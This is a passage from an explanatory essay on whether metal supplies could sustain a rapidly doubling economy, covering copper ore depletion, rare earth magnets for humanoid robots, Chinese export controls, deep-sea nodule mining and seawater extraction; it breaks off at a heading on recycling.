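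The chemistry behind the idea is sound. Silicates can hold only a little copper, and any surplus in the rock tends to form copper minerals. It is much harder to establish how little rock lies between the two groups. Nearly all the measurements come from places where companies hoped to mine, and companies have no reason to map rock with 0.05 percent copper, so the apparent gap may partly reflect where people have drilled.

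Mining experience doesn't settle the matter either, because grinding and flotation are practical only down to a grade of about 0.2 percent, and the supposed barrier is at about 0.1 percent. The size of the jump is also uncertain, and it would be smaller if a leaching method could dissolve some of the copper without destroying the rock.

Even a large jump in the energy needed per kilogram wouldn't make copper unobtainable. At a typical mine today, producing copper in concentrate takes about 24 megajoules per kilogram, according to Koppelaar and Koppelaar. At a hundred times that, the present output of 23 million tonnes a year would take about 55 exajoules, or 9 percent of the energy the world uses, which would be a heavy burden for a rich economy. At a thousand times, it would take about 550 exajoules, nearly all the energy the world uses, and copper would become a luxury.

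### How many doublings the copper allows

The amount of copper above the barrier determines how soon this would matter. USGS (2026) estimates that, as of 2015, identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper and undiscovered deposits another 3.5 billion. Including the copper mined before then, the total is 5.6 billion tonnes. Binder similarly puts total resources at 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

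At today's copper intensity (the copper used per unit of output), each doubling of the economy doubles the total copper ever mined, now about 0.8 billion tonnes. Past production and identified deposits together allow 1.4 doublings, and the full 5.6 billion tonnes allow 2.8. If mine output doubled every year from its present level, the total ever mined would reach 5.6 billion tonnes in the eighth year.

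Such estimates have grown a great deal. The 1970 estimate for identified and undiscovered resources together was only 1.6 billion tonnes, according to USGS (2026). But even if three times the present estimate were left in the ground, the economy could double only about one and a half more times.

Binder used published data on how much copper deposits hold at each grade to estimate how poor the ore would become along the way. The table gives his grades for the poorest ore in use and the equipment needed per tonne of copper, relative to that for 0.5 percent ore. The last two columns show the results of applying the copper line shown by Fizaine and Court and the surface-mine formula of Koppelaar and Koppelaar to the same grades.

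| Size of economy | Poorest ore | Mining equipment per tonne (Binder) | Energy, whole chain (copper line) | Energy, mining and milling (Koppelaar and Koppelaar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 2.8 times | 260 times |

The last column extrapolates far beyond the data and is almost certainly wrong for the poorest ores, but it shows how much the results depend on a rule that nobody has tested at these grades. Today's average grade is also uncertain. If it is 0.76 percent, as Koppelaar and Koppelaar estimate, equipment per tonne would rise fivefold in the largest economy instead of 3.3-fold.

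The bottom row has a more basic problem, which is that the copper ore would run out first. At today's copper intensity, an economy ten times today's size would require 8 billion tonnes of copper in total, more than the 5.6 billion that anyone expects to find. Binder says only that it would need over 5 billion, and adds that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down there.

### Iron, aluminium and nickel

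Known resources of iron and aluminium don't look much larger than those of copper relative to present use. The table uses Binder's figures, except for the amount of copper, which comes from the USGS. The third column applies the formula for a finite stock, with output doubling every year. The figures for iron and nickel are minimums.

| Metal | Resources, in years of present output | Years with yearly doubling | Equipment per tonne, economy 2 times larger | 5 times | 10 times |
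|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 220 | 7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 95 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Iron | 320 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 120–170 | 6–7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The metals differ mainly in what remains after the listed deposits are gone. Ordinary rock contains about 8 percent aluminium and 5 percent iron, and neither metal has a mineralogical barrier. Iron mines now work ore containing 30 to 65 percent iron, so moving from the best ore to the worst roughly doubles the rock mined per tonne of iron. Companies that ran out of bauxite, the usual aluminium ore, could turn to clay or to the ash from coal power stations. They would need new processes and more energy, but far less than a hundred times as much. The six to eight years in the table would be a real constraint for copper and nickel, but the figures for iron and aluminium are that low mostly because nobody has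 needed to count the poorer material.

The outlook for nickel is in some ways worse than for copper. According to work by Priester and colleagues that Binder cites, the richest tenth of the ore holds only 1.7 percent of nickel resources, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron and zinc, so miners have little rich ore to use first. Recent growth has come from laterites, soft tropical ores that mostly lie near the surface, but an economy five times larger would need laterites with only 0.7 percent nickel. Seabed nodules might then hold costs down.

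### The effect on the growth rate

Binder expects metal depletion to lower the growth rate by only 0.02 a year, which seems small given these increases. He estimated this by raising the amount of capital that each kind of mining needs in his emergency-staffing economy, which grows at 0.788 a year without depletion or delays. The table shows the resulting growth rate.

| Ore | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
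|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and others | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |

Binder expects the first group to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and the second about 1.5 times. According to the table, these changes together would reduce the growth rate by slightly less than 0.01 a year, so 0.02 is, if anything, too high. Even 0.02 would lengthen the doubling time by only about eight days. The effect is small because all mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain behind new investment, and copper is a fraction of that. Oil and gas are a much bigger part of the mining sector, and Binder finds that their depletion would slow growth far more.

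Errors in the grade rule would change the result only slightly. If copper mining needed five times as much capital, as the higher starting grade implies, growth would fall by 0.008. With 20 times as much capital, it would fall by 0.037.

The calculation doesn't account for the depletion of copper ore. It gives the growth rate of an economy whose mining costs rise once and then stay constant, but in reality they would rise with every doubling of output. After about three doublings at today's copper intensity, the ore above the barrier would be gone. To keep growing at the same pace, the economy would then have to halve its copper use per unit of output with each doubling or mine ordinary rock.

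Binder's figures allow a rough guess at how much mining ordinary rock would slow growth. In his table, the doubling time rises almost exactly in proportion to the extra capital. If that continued, a hundredfold increase for copper and its group would lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.1 years, and a thousandfold increase to about three years. Both are underestimates, because they leave out the power plants needed to supply the extra energy. But they support Binder's view, given in his interview with Moorhouse, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. An economy with enough energy could keep growing without good copper ore, though perhaps several times more slowly if it found no substitute.

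## Rare earths, by-product metals and silicon for robots and chips

Robots and chips also need materials mined in far smaller amounts than copper. The motors in a robot's joints contain magnets made with rare earths, which are 17 chemically similar metals. Some chips need gallium, germanium or indium, and nearly all need extremely pure silicon. Most of these elements are plentiful in the ground. Their supply depends more on refineries, most of which are in China, and, for several of them, on how much of another metal is mined.

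### The magnet in a robot's joint

An electric motor turns because the current in its copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against a set of magnets. Stronger magnets give a motor of the same size more turning force, which matters a great deal in a robot because each arm has to lift its own motors. Robot makers therefore use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are among the strongest permanent magnets available. The magnets need no current to maintain their field, so a joint can hold its position without using much power.

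Heat weakens these magnets, and the coils of a robot motor can reach 155°C. Magnet makers replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which help the magnet keep its field when hot but weaken it slightly. Terbium is 2.5 times as effective per gram as dysprosium and more than four times as expensive. Both are "heavy" rare earths, while neodymium and its close relative praseodymium are "light" ones.

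Published estimates put 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets in a humanoid robot, according to Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Robot companies don't disclose which heat rating they use, so Alden assumed magnets rated for 120 to 150°C. He also assumed that manufacturers apply dysprosium by grain-boundary diffusion, which halves the amount they need. On these assumptions, a robot contains 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Magnets one heat rating higher would need up to 50 percent more dysprosium.

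### From a million to a billion robots a year

Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040. Building them would take 186 times the world's yearly output of neodymium magnets, according to *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* by Adamas Intelligence, a market-research firm that sells reports on the magnet trade. The firm's managing director later gave a looser figure of more than 100 times in an interview with S&P Global (2026).

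The 186-fold figure means that a year's output would be enough for about 54 million robots. Those robots would need 215,000 tonnes of magnets, at 4 kg per robot. As a rough check, the world sold about 87,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in 2024, according to Alden's data, and that could make at most 300,000 tonnes of magnets.

The table compares how much of each metal robots need with present supply. The last two columns use the middle of Alden's range for each metal and count a tonne of terbium as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium.

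| Robots a year | Magnets (Adamas Intelligence) | Neodymium and praseodymium (Alden) | Dysprosium and terbium (Alden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% of supply | 1% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1.9 times supply | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion | 19 times | 11 times | 12 times |

Making a million robots a year would hardly affect the market. Electric cars already use as much heavy rare earth as 26 million robots would. At 100 million a year, robots alone would need more than today's entire supply, and at a billion a year, magnet output would have to double about four times.

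The figure of a billion robots a year comes from Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which estimates what car factories could make if they switched to robots. These factories produce about 135 million tonnes of cars a year. Converting half of that capacity by weight to 80-kg robots would yield roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, though Todd says some other input could run short first. Weight is a poor guide to magnet demand, because magnets make up about 5 percent of a robot and only 0.1 percent of a typical electric car.

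Adamas calls the 10-billion scenario unrealistic, mainly because robot output would have to rise by 99 percent a year throughout the 2030s. It expects production to reach less than 1 percent of the scenario's level. But an industrial explosion would involve this kind of yearly doubling, so Adamas is assuming that no such explosion happens. The scenario is more useful for showing how much magnets stand out from the other materials. The same robots would take 14 times the present yearly output of lithium, 8 times that of cobalt and only 4 times that of copper.

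### The balance problem

Rare earths occur together in ore, in proportions that depend on the deposit, so a company that wants dysprosium has to mine the others too. The world used about 194,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. Only 2,700 tonnes of that was dysprosium, or about one tonne for every 70 tonnes of other rare earths. Nearly half of the total was light rare earths such as cerium and lanthanum, which go into catalysts and glass polish and sell for very little.

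If rare earth mining grew to supply a billion robots a year, it would also yield about a million tonnes a year of these cheap metals, ten times current sales. The IEA warns that a lack of buyers for them can make a mine unprofitable. This seems a modest obstacle if magnets are valuable enough. The four magnet metals already bring in 96 percent of the industry's revenue, so a mine that gave the rest away would need to charge only about 4 percent more for those four, plus enough to cover storing the surplus.

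The balance between light and heavy magnet metals could cause more trouble. Robots would need about 16 parts light to 1 part heavy, close to the present supply ratio of 18 to 1, so a robot boom alone wouldn't upset the balance much. But if robots worked in hotter conditions than Alden assumed, dysprosium (heavy) would run short well before neodymium (light). Most large light rare earth deposits contain only traces of dysprosium.

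The main source of heavy rare earths is a type of clay found in southern China and Myanmar. Miners wash the metals out with a salt solution instead of crushing rock, and a clay project needs about half the capital of a hard-rock one. Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, mostly at informal sites. The salt-solution method can poison groundwater, and the IEA is unsure how far production from clays can expand.

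### Metals that come from other metals' ore

Gallium, germanium, indium and most cobalt are by-product metals, which companies obtain mainly while producing other metals. Gallium comes mostly from aluminium ore, germanium and indium mostly from zinc ore, and cobalt from copper and nickel ore. There are no indium or germanium mines, according to an article on the website Resilience.

A higher price therefore raises supply in stages. First, refineries use more of their existing capacity. The producers listed in the USGS's *Indium* (2026) made about 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025 and had capacity for about 1,700, so they could increase output by about half if they could get the raw material. Next, smelters that now discard indium can install equipment to recover it. Once they capture nearly all of it, supply can grow only as fast as zinc mining, because zinc ore contains too little indium to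 justify opening a mine for it.

In an economy where everything doubled each year, this ceiling would double too, because mines would produce twice as much zinc, aluminium ore and copper. A shortage would occur only if demand for the by-product grew faster than demand for the main metal. That could easily happen in the early years, when companies would be expanding chip factories and data centres faster than the production of zinc goods.

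By-product supply also depends on copper smelters, which are now struggling. Smelters charge mining companies a fee for processing concentrate, and in 2026 the standard fee fell to zero, according to the IEA. Many smelters now rely on selling by-products to stay in business. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70 percent of capacity in 2025, and if they close, the world will depend even more on Chinese smelters.

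Cobalt prices rose by about 130 percent in 2025 and early 2026, mainly because of export restrictions by the Democratic Republic of the Congo rather than geological scarcity.

### Scarcity in the ground and concentration in China

World reserves of rare earths exceed 90 million tonnes of oxide, enough for about 400 years at the present rate of use, compared with just over 40 years for copper. Even if the world made a billion robots a year, rare earth reserves would last more than 30 years, although dysprosium might run out sooner.

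China has about half of these reserves, and its share rises at each later stage. In 2024 it accounted for 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of magnet production. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets. Its refining share fell to 84 percent in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. China's share of raw gallium production is even higher, at 99 percent, according to the USGS's *Gallium* (2026). Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing raw gallium between 2013 and 2016.

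According to the IEA, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Geological scarcity would make them expensive in China too, so it doesn't explain the shortage elsewhere.

Refining is hard to move because rare earths are chemically so similar. A plant separates them by mixing two liquids that attract each metal slightly differently, and must repeat this dozens or even hundreds of times. China has experienced companies, equipment makers and cheap chemicals. Only one company outside China sells machines for grain-boundary diffusion, which reduces the dysprosium a magnet needs, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Robot makers that buy magnets from outside China may therefore struggle to get the dysprosium savings that Alden assumes.

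#### Export controls in late 2026

Since April 2025, China has required licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply at first, and some carmakers in other countries had to halt production. China later granted licences and trade recovered, but the requirement remains in force, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Neodymium and praseodymium need no licence.

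China then imposed much wider controls in October 2025, adding five more rare earths and covering foreign products made with Chinese material or technology. It suspended them a month later, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Sales to the US military remain illegal, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

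#### New plants elsewhere

Magnet factories opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, and companies have announced about 14 more outside China, not counting those already under construction. If every existing and planned plant outside China succeeds, together they will make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035. That would be enough for 14 million robots at 4 kg each, but only if none went to cars, wind turbines or other uses. Refineries outside China now produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for fewer than 9 million robots. Production of heavy rare earths outside China is further behind, and Brazil's Serra Verde mine is the only significant source outside Asia. New gallium projects are at the announcement stage in five countries, including Australia and Canada.

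The IEA estimates that supplying all rare earth demand outside China would take $60 billion of investment over ten years, compared with $800 billion for copper, nickel, lithium and cobalt worldwide. Robot makers could also afford much higher prices. At the average price implied by the IEA's figures, the rare earths in one robot cost about $70. Even at ten times that price, they would be a small part of the cost of a $100,000 robot. Time is a greater difficulty than money, since new rare earth mining projects take about eight years.

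### Silicon

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, so the element itself will never run short. The difficulty is purifying it. Furnaces first turn quartz into silicon that is about 99 percent pure. Chemical plants convert this to a gas, distil it and turn it back into a solid with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers then melt the solid in a quartz bowl, slowly pull out a single large crystal and slice it into wafers.

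Refining to this standard takes several times as much electricity per kilogram as making aluminium, but chips need very little silicon. The world's chipmakers use about 8 square kilometres of wafers a year, which weigh only about 14,000 tonnes because each wafer is less than a millimetre thick. Even at a generous 1,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the total would be about 0.05 percent of the world's electricity. Solar panels use far more silicon but can tolerate more impurities.

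The quartz bowls must also be extremely pure, or they would contaminate the melt. Most of the quartz for them comes from one district, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, before chipmakers ran short. A longer closure would have hurt chipmakers, but manufacturers can make pure quartz synthetically at a higher price, so dependence on Spruce Pine is more a risk of interruption than a limit on growth.

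Wafer production could be a longer-lasting constraint. Five companies make most of the world's wafers, and a new plant takes about two years to build and bring up to standard. If the economy doubled every year, these companies would have to plan for four times the present demand when they started building a plant.

### Gearboxes before magnets

Robot production is still so small that ordinary parts would run out long before rare earths did. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that companies built 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They then divided the world output of each component by the number in one robot, which gives the most robots that could be built if no one else bought that component.

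Precision gearboxes limit humanoid robot output more than any other part. They convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement at the joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes of the required quality a year, and each humanoid needs six, which limits output to about 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cycloidal gearboxes, another type, gives the same limit. Most other parts are far from limiting output. For example, the world makes 7 billion cameras a year.

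The table combines these ceilings with the magnet figures, which Denain and Rivière's published tables don't include. The last column gives the number of doublings from 2025 robot production.

| Humanoids a year | What runs short at present output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Planetary and cycloidal gearboxes | 5 |
| 1–1.5 million | A third type of gearbox, torque sensors, position sensors, roller screws | 6–7 |
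| 2.5–4.5 million | Other screws, motion controllers, servo motors | 7–8 |
| 8–9 million | Neodymium and praseodymium refined outside China | 9 |
| 54–95 million | World supply of magnets, dysprosium and neodymium | 12 |

Complex hands would lower the first ceiling. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, robots could need three times as many gearboxes. But Alden argues that gearboxes are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers. This is compatible with the Epoch figures at present production levels, since robots use only about 3 percent of the available gearboxes.

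Companies that can't get enough precision gearboxes could also switch to a design that uses more magnets. Western humanoids tend to have high-ratio gearboxes and small motors, with about 2 kg of magnets, while many Chinese ones have simple gears and large motors, with up to 4.5 kg. Switching from the first design to the second would mean reaching the magnet limit about one doubling of production sooner.

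The gearbox limit should be the easier one to raise. Gearboxes must be made to micrometre tolerances but don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies can build a factory in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter. If demand for robots surged, Denain and Rivière think gearbox output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They assume that humans do all the engineering and factory work. Even 10 million robots would take less than a fifth of the world's magnets, so magnets are unlikely to limit worldwide production this decade, though a Chinese embargo could limit production outside China.

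Whether magnets become a limit in the 2030s depends on how fast robot production grows. If production doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would reach 54 million robots a year in about 2037. Mining companies could open new rare earth mines by then if they committed to them before the end of the decade. But humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. At that pace it would reach the same level in 2031, and mines that take eight years to develop would open too late.

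## Metals from the seabed and from seawater

The ocean contains metal in lumps of rock on the deep seabed and in dissolved salts. The lumps hold a large amount of nickel and about twice as much cobalt as all known deposits on land, but only ten years' worth of copper at the present rate of mining. Seawater holds enough magnesium and lithium for many doublings of output, but very little copper.

### Polymetallic nodules

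Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps made mostly of manganese and iron oxides. They form around a hard core, such as a shark's tooth, on muddy plains four to six kilometres below the surface. Hein, Koschinsky and Kuhn explain in *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials* that other metals stick to the oxides as these build up. Nickel, copper and cobalt together can make up 2.5 to 3 percent of a nodule's weight, according to the German ocean research centre GEOMAR. A nodule grows by roughly a centimetre in a million years, so for miners the nodules are a finite stock.

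The largest known nodule field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining in international waters, estimates that the zone holds 21 billion tonnes of nodules, according to the encyclopedia article *Clarion–Clipperton zone*. The table compares the metal in the nodules with what mines on land produce.

| Metal | In the zone's nodules (million tonnes) | Mined per year (million tonnes) | Years of present output |
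|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 5,950 | 20 | 300 |
| Cobalt | 50 | 0.3 | 170 |
| Nickel | 270 | 3.9 | 70 |
| Copper | 230 | 23 | 10 |

The total is only a rough estimate. Spread over the whole zone, 21 billion tonnes would be less than 5 kg per square metre, but Ocean Mining Intel's *The 5-Minute Briefing* gives an average of 15 kg. The higher figure probably describes the richer patches that companies have studied. One of these, NORI Area D, has about 14 kg per square metre, going by resource figures that S&P Global reported. Only 4 million of its 356 million tonnes are in the most certain category, "measured". Companies couldn't collect everything, because some ground is too steep and the ISA has set aside thirteen areas for conservation.

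### Collecting and processing nodules

A remotely operated vehicle drives across the seabed and picks up the nodules, usually with jets of water. A long pipe called a riser carries them to a ship, which separates them from the water and mud.

In 2022 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and its Swiss partner Allseas ran the largest nodule-mining trial since the 1970s. Their vehicle drove 80 km and gathered about 4,500 tonnes of nodules. A riser pipe brought just over 3,000 tonnes to the surface, at up to 86 tonnes an hour.

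A ship that kept up this rate all year would raise about 760,000 tonnes. Around a quarter of that would be water, and the rest would contain about 7,300 tonnes of nickel and 6,200 tonnes of copper. Matching the output of the world's nickel mines would take more than 500 such ships, and matching its copper mines would take about 3,700. If each ship collected four times as fast, the numbers would fall to about 130 and 900. A fleet that started with one of these faster ships and doubled every year would need seven years to match present nickel output and ten to match copper.

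Lifting nodules from the deep seabed takes relatively little energy. They are about twice as dense as seawater, so the water supports about half their weight, and raising them 4.5 km takes at least 2.6 megajoules per kilogram of copper. Even if the pumps wasted three-quarters of their energy, the lift would need about 10 megajoules, compared with around 53 for producing copper from 0.5 percent ore on land.

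Processing is harder because the valuable metals are scattered through the oxides instead of forming separate grains. Flotation therefore doesn't work, and a plant has to treat the whole nodule. The Metals Company heats the nodules with coal and melts them in an electric furnace. Nickel, copper and cobalt sink to the bottom as an alloy, while the manganese stays in the slag, which can be used to make manganese alloys for steel. According to the investor site MarketBeat (2025), the company has made battery-grade nickel and cobalt compounds by smelting the alloy further and treating it with acid, and it plans a collection trial in Japanese waters in early 2027.

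Nodules also have a balance problem, as rare earths do. Supplying as much copper as the world now mines would take 2.1 billion tonnes of nodules a year. Those nodules would also contain seven times the nickel and 30 times the manganese that the world now mines.

### Damage and recovery

Much of the seabed in the zone is soft clay, and the nodules are often the only hard surface animals can attach to, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Clarion-Clipperton Zone* (2017). A collector removes the nodules along with the top few centimetres of mud, and stirs up a cloud of sediment that settles nearby.

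Eva Stewart and colleagues at London's Natural History Museum counted small animals in the mud before and after the 2022 trial. Two months afterwards, the vehicle's tracks contained 37 percent fewer animals and 32 percent fewer species. Where only the sediment cloud had settled, the number of animals didn't fall, but the mix of species changed.

Older tests show how slowly the seabed recovers. Daniel Jones and colleagues at Britain's National Oceanography Centre returned to a 1979 test site 44 years later and found the tracks still visible. Some small and mobile animals had come back, but large animals that live attached to the seabed were still rare. In the Peru Basin, where scientists ploughed a patch of seabed in 1989, microbes in the disturbed mud were still up to four times less active 26 years later.

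These experiments disturbed small areas, which animals from the surrounding seabed could recolonise. Commercial mining would clear much larger areas. At the zone's average nodule density, matching today's copper output would mean clearing about 450,000 square kilometres a year, more than the area of California. Animals that need nodules would have nowhere to settle there for millions of years.

### Who may mine

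No company has begun commercial mining of the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining beyond national waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But it has no rules for commercial mining, and its July 2026 session ended without agreement on them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

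The United States never joined the convention and is considering permits under its own 1980 law. The Metals Company has applied for a licence to explore and a permit to mine in international waters. In September conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for certifying the exploration application without releasing the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). It aims to have its mining system running in the last quarter of 2027, according to Edison Group's company-funded research, *The Metals Company* (2026).

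The head of the ISA has said that mining without its approval would violate international law. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company that hold ISA contracts have taken the ISA to an international tribunal over its inquiry into whether contractors are following the rules. In July the tribunal told the ISA to explain its procedures to the subsidiaries, but the case continues.

The US government has more freedom in its own waters. On 19 November 2026 it auctioned two 20-year leases near American Samoa, and the startup Wetstone U.S. Ventures won both with the minimum bid of $3 million each, as Wieffering (2026) reported in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*. Wetstone may survey the seabed but needs further environmental approval to mine. Three days before the auction, a court ruled that the government's review of the risk to endangered species broke the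 law.

By the end of July, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. They argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to judge the damage from mining, which may be irreversible. James Michel, a former president of Seychelles, calls a pause "a commitment to sound science" in *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* (2026). Some delegates also doubt that the ISA would earn much from mining and fear that countries with mines on land would lose income.

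Gerard Barron, who runs The Metals Company, describes seabed mining as "picking up rocks" and a moratorium as "a vote against science", as Brooks (2026) reported in *The Metals Company CEO claims destructive industry is only “picking up rocks”*, an article for Greenpeace, which opposes the industry. The second remark has some merit, since mining companies pay for much of the research in the zone. Many have spent less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules. But research could continue during a pause if governments paid for it, and waiting does little harm while land deposits can still meet demand. An economy that doubled every year would strengthen the case for mining, at least for nickel and cobalt. It would also strengthen the case for caution, because mining could spread across the zone before anyone had measured how the first sites recovered.

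### Metals dissolved in seawater

Extracting a dissolved metal means gathering atoms that are spread thinly through the water. Thermodynamics sets the minimum work. In a dilute solution, the free energy of one mole of a substance (about 6 × 10²³ particles) includes a term RT ln x, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the substance's share of all the particles. This term is zero for the pure substance, where x is 1. Since the ocean is so large that removing one mole hardly changes x, the minimum work per mole is

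W = 0 − RT ln x = RT ln(1/x)

At 25°C, RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. For lithium, x is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, so ln(1/x) is 14.6 and W is 36 kilojoules per mole. A mole of lithium weighs 6.9 grams, so the minimum is 5.2 megajoules per kilogram. The table compares this minimum with the energy needed to raise the water 10 metres, assuming perfect pumps and a plant that captures every atom.

| Metal | Grams per tonne of seawater | Total in the ocean (tonnes) | Minimum work (MJ/kg) | Water per kg of metal (tonnes) | Pumping (MJ/kg) |
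|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 1,290 | 1,800 trillion | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Lithium | 0.17 | 240 billion | 5.2 | 5,900 | 580 |
| Copper | about 0.0002 | about 0.3 billion | 0.9 | 5 million | 490,000 |

Copper is over six million times as dilute in seawater as magnesium. The minimum work needed to extract a kilogram is only slightly higher for copper, because it rises with the logarithm of the dilution, but the amount of water that must be processed rises in direct proportion to the dilution. Pumping enough seawater to replace today's copper mines would take about 18 times the energy the world now uses, and the plants would have to process a twelfth of the ocean each year.

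Pumping seawater to extract lithium is affordable. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, pumping would cost about $16 per kilogram of lithium, while a kilogram of lithium sells for about $53 when the usual compound, lithium carbonate, costs $10 a kilogram. Plants could save most of the pumping cost by using water that others already pump, but there isn't enough of it. The world's desalination plants take in about 240 million tonnes of seawater a day, which contains only 5 percent of the lithium that mines produce daily.

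Sorbents, materials that bind the wanted metal, are the other large cost. A lithium sorbent has to separate each lithium atom from about 19,000 sodium atoms. Acid then washes the lithium off, and the sorbent wears out with repeated use. If a kilogram of sorbent captured 20 grams of lithium per cycle and lasted 50 cycles, it would yield one kilogram of lithium, so a sorbent costing $50 a kilogram would add $50 to the cost of each kilogram of lithium. Hanging sorbents in an ocean current, as researchers have also done for uranium, avoids pumping, but the sorbents still have to be bought.

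Membranes are an alternative. In 2021 researchers at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology used an electric current to draw lithium from Red Sea water through a ceramic membrane. This took 76 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of lithium, about 50 times the theoretical minimum, excluding the energy for pumping. Nobody yet extracts lithium from ordinary seawater commercially, and copper extraction from seawater is even less developed.

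Magnesium and bromine have both been extracted from seawater commercially. Dow Chemical produced magnesium this way in Texas from 1941 to 1998. It added lime to make magnesium hydroxide settle out, converted the hydroxide to magnesium chloride with acid, and split the chloride with electricity. That last step takes at least 24 megajoules per kilogram of magnesium, far more than separating the magnesium from the water. Most magnesium metal now comes from rock in China, where it is cheaper to make. Dow also extracted bromine, which isn't a metal, from seawater in the 1930s, but most bromine now comes from saltier sources such as the Dead Sea.

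### Brines and mine tailings

The hot brine that geothermal power plants pump up near California's Salton Sea contains about 200 grams of lithium per tonne, over 1,000 times as much as seawater. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2023 that the field could hold 3.4 million tonnes of lithium, equal to 12 years of present world output. Companies already use sorbents to extract lithium commercially from salt-lake brines in Argentina and China, but hot brines are harder to treat because they contain silica and metals that clog equipment. Hot brines could provide lithium sooner than seawater, but published lithium resources already include them, so they add no further doublings.

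Tailings, the ground-up waste from ore mills, still contain some metal. If mills have lost an average of 15 percent of the copper in their ore, mining 800 million tonnes so far has left about 140 million tonnes in tailings, equal to six years of present output. One company in Chile recovers nearly 30,000 tonnes of copper a year, mostly from tailings of the El Teniente mine. Reprocessing avoids digging and most of the grinding, so tailings could help in the first years of fast growth, before new mines open. But even complete recovery would add only 0.04 of a doubling to the world's copper resources.

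### How many doublings the ocean adds

The table shows how much longer each metal would last if output doubled every year and the ocean's stock were added to the known stock on land. The nodule figures cover only the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and assume complete recovery.

| Metal and source | Land stock, in years of present output | Ocean stock, in years of present output | Doublings added |
|---|---|---|---|
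| Copper, nodules | 220 | 10 | less than 0.1 |
| Copper, seawater | 220 | 12 | less than 0.1 |
| Nickel, nodules | 95 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Cobalt, nodules | 85 | 170 | 1.6 |
| Manganese, nodules | 85 (reserves only) | 300 | about 2 |
| Lithium, seawater | 400 | 830,000 | 11 |
| Magnesium, seawater | very large | 1.8 billion | up to 30 |

The manganese figure is too high, because land resources are larger than reserves. Counting nodules outside the zone might raise the figures for the other metals. A recent estimate for all the world's oceans is 210 billion tonnes of nodules, ten times the figure for the zone. If all of those nodules were as rich in copper as those in the zone, which is unlikely, they would add about half a doubling.

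Energy would limit the extraction of lithium and magnesium from seawater long before the metals ran short. After 12 doublings of lithium output, pumping the seawater would take as much energy as the world uses now. Splitting magnesium chloride would take that much after fewer than 15 doublings of magnesium output.

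## Why recycling supplies little during fast growth

Recyclers can melt down the copper, steel and aluminium in worn-out buildings, machines and cables. Scrap supplies about a third of the world's copper and steel. But much of it comes from products made decades ago, when the economy was smaller. The faster an economy grows, the smaller the share of its current metal needs that those old products can meet.

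### The recycling formula

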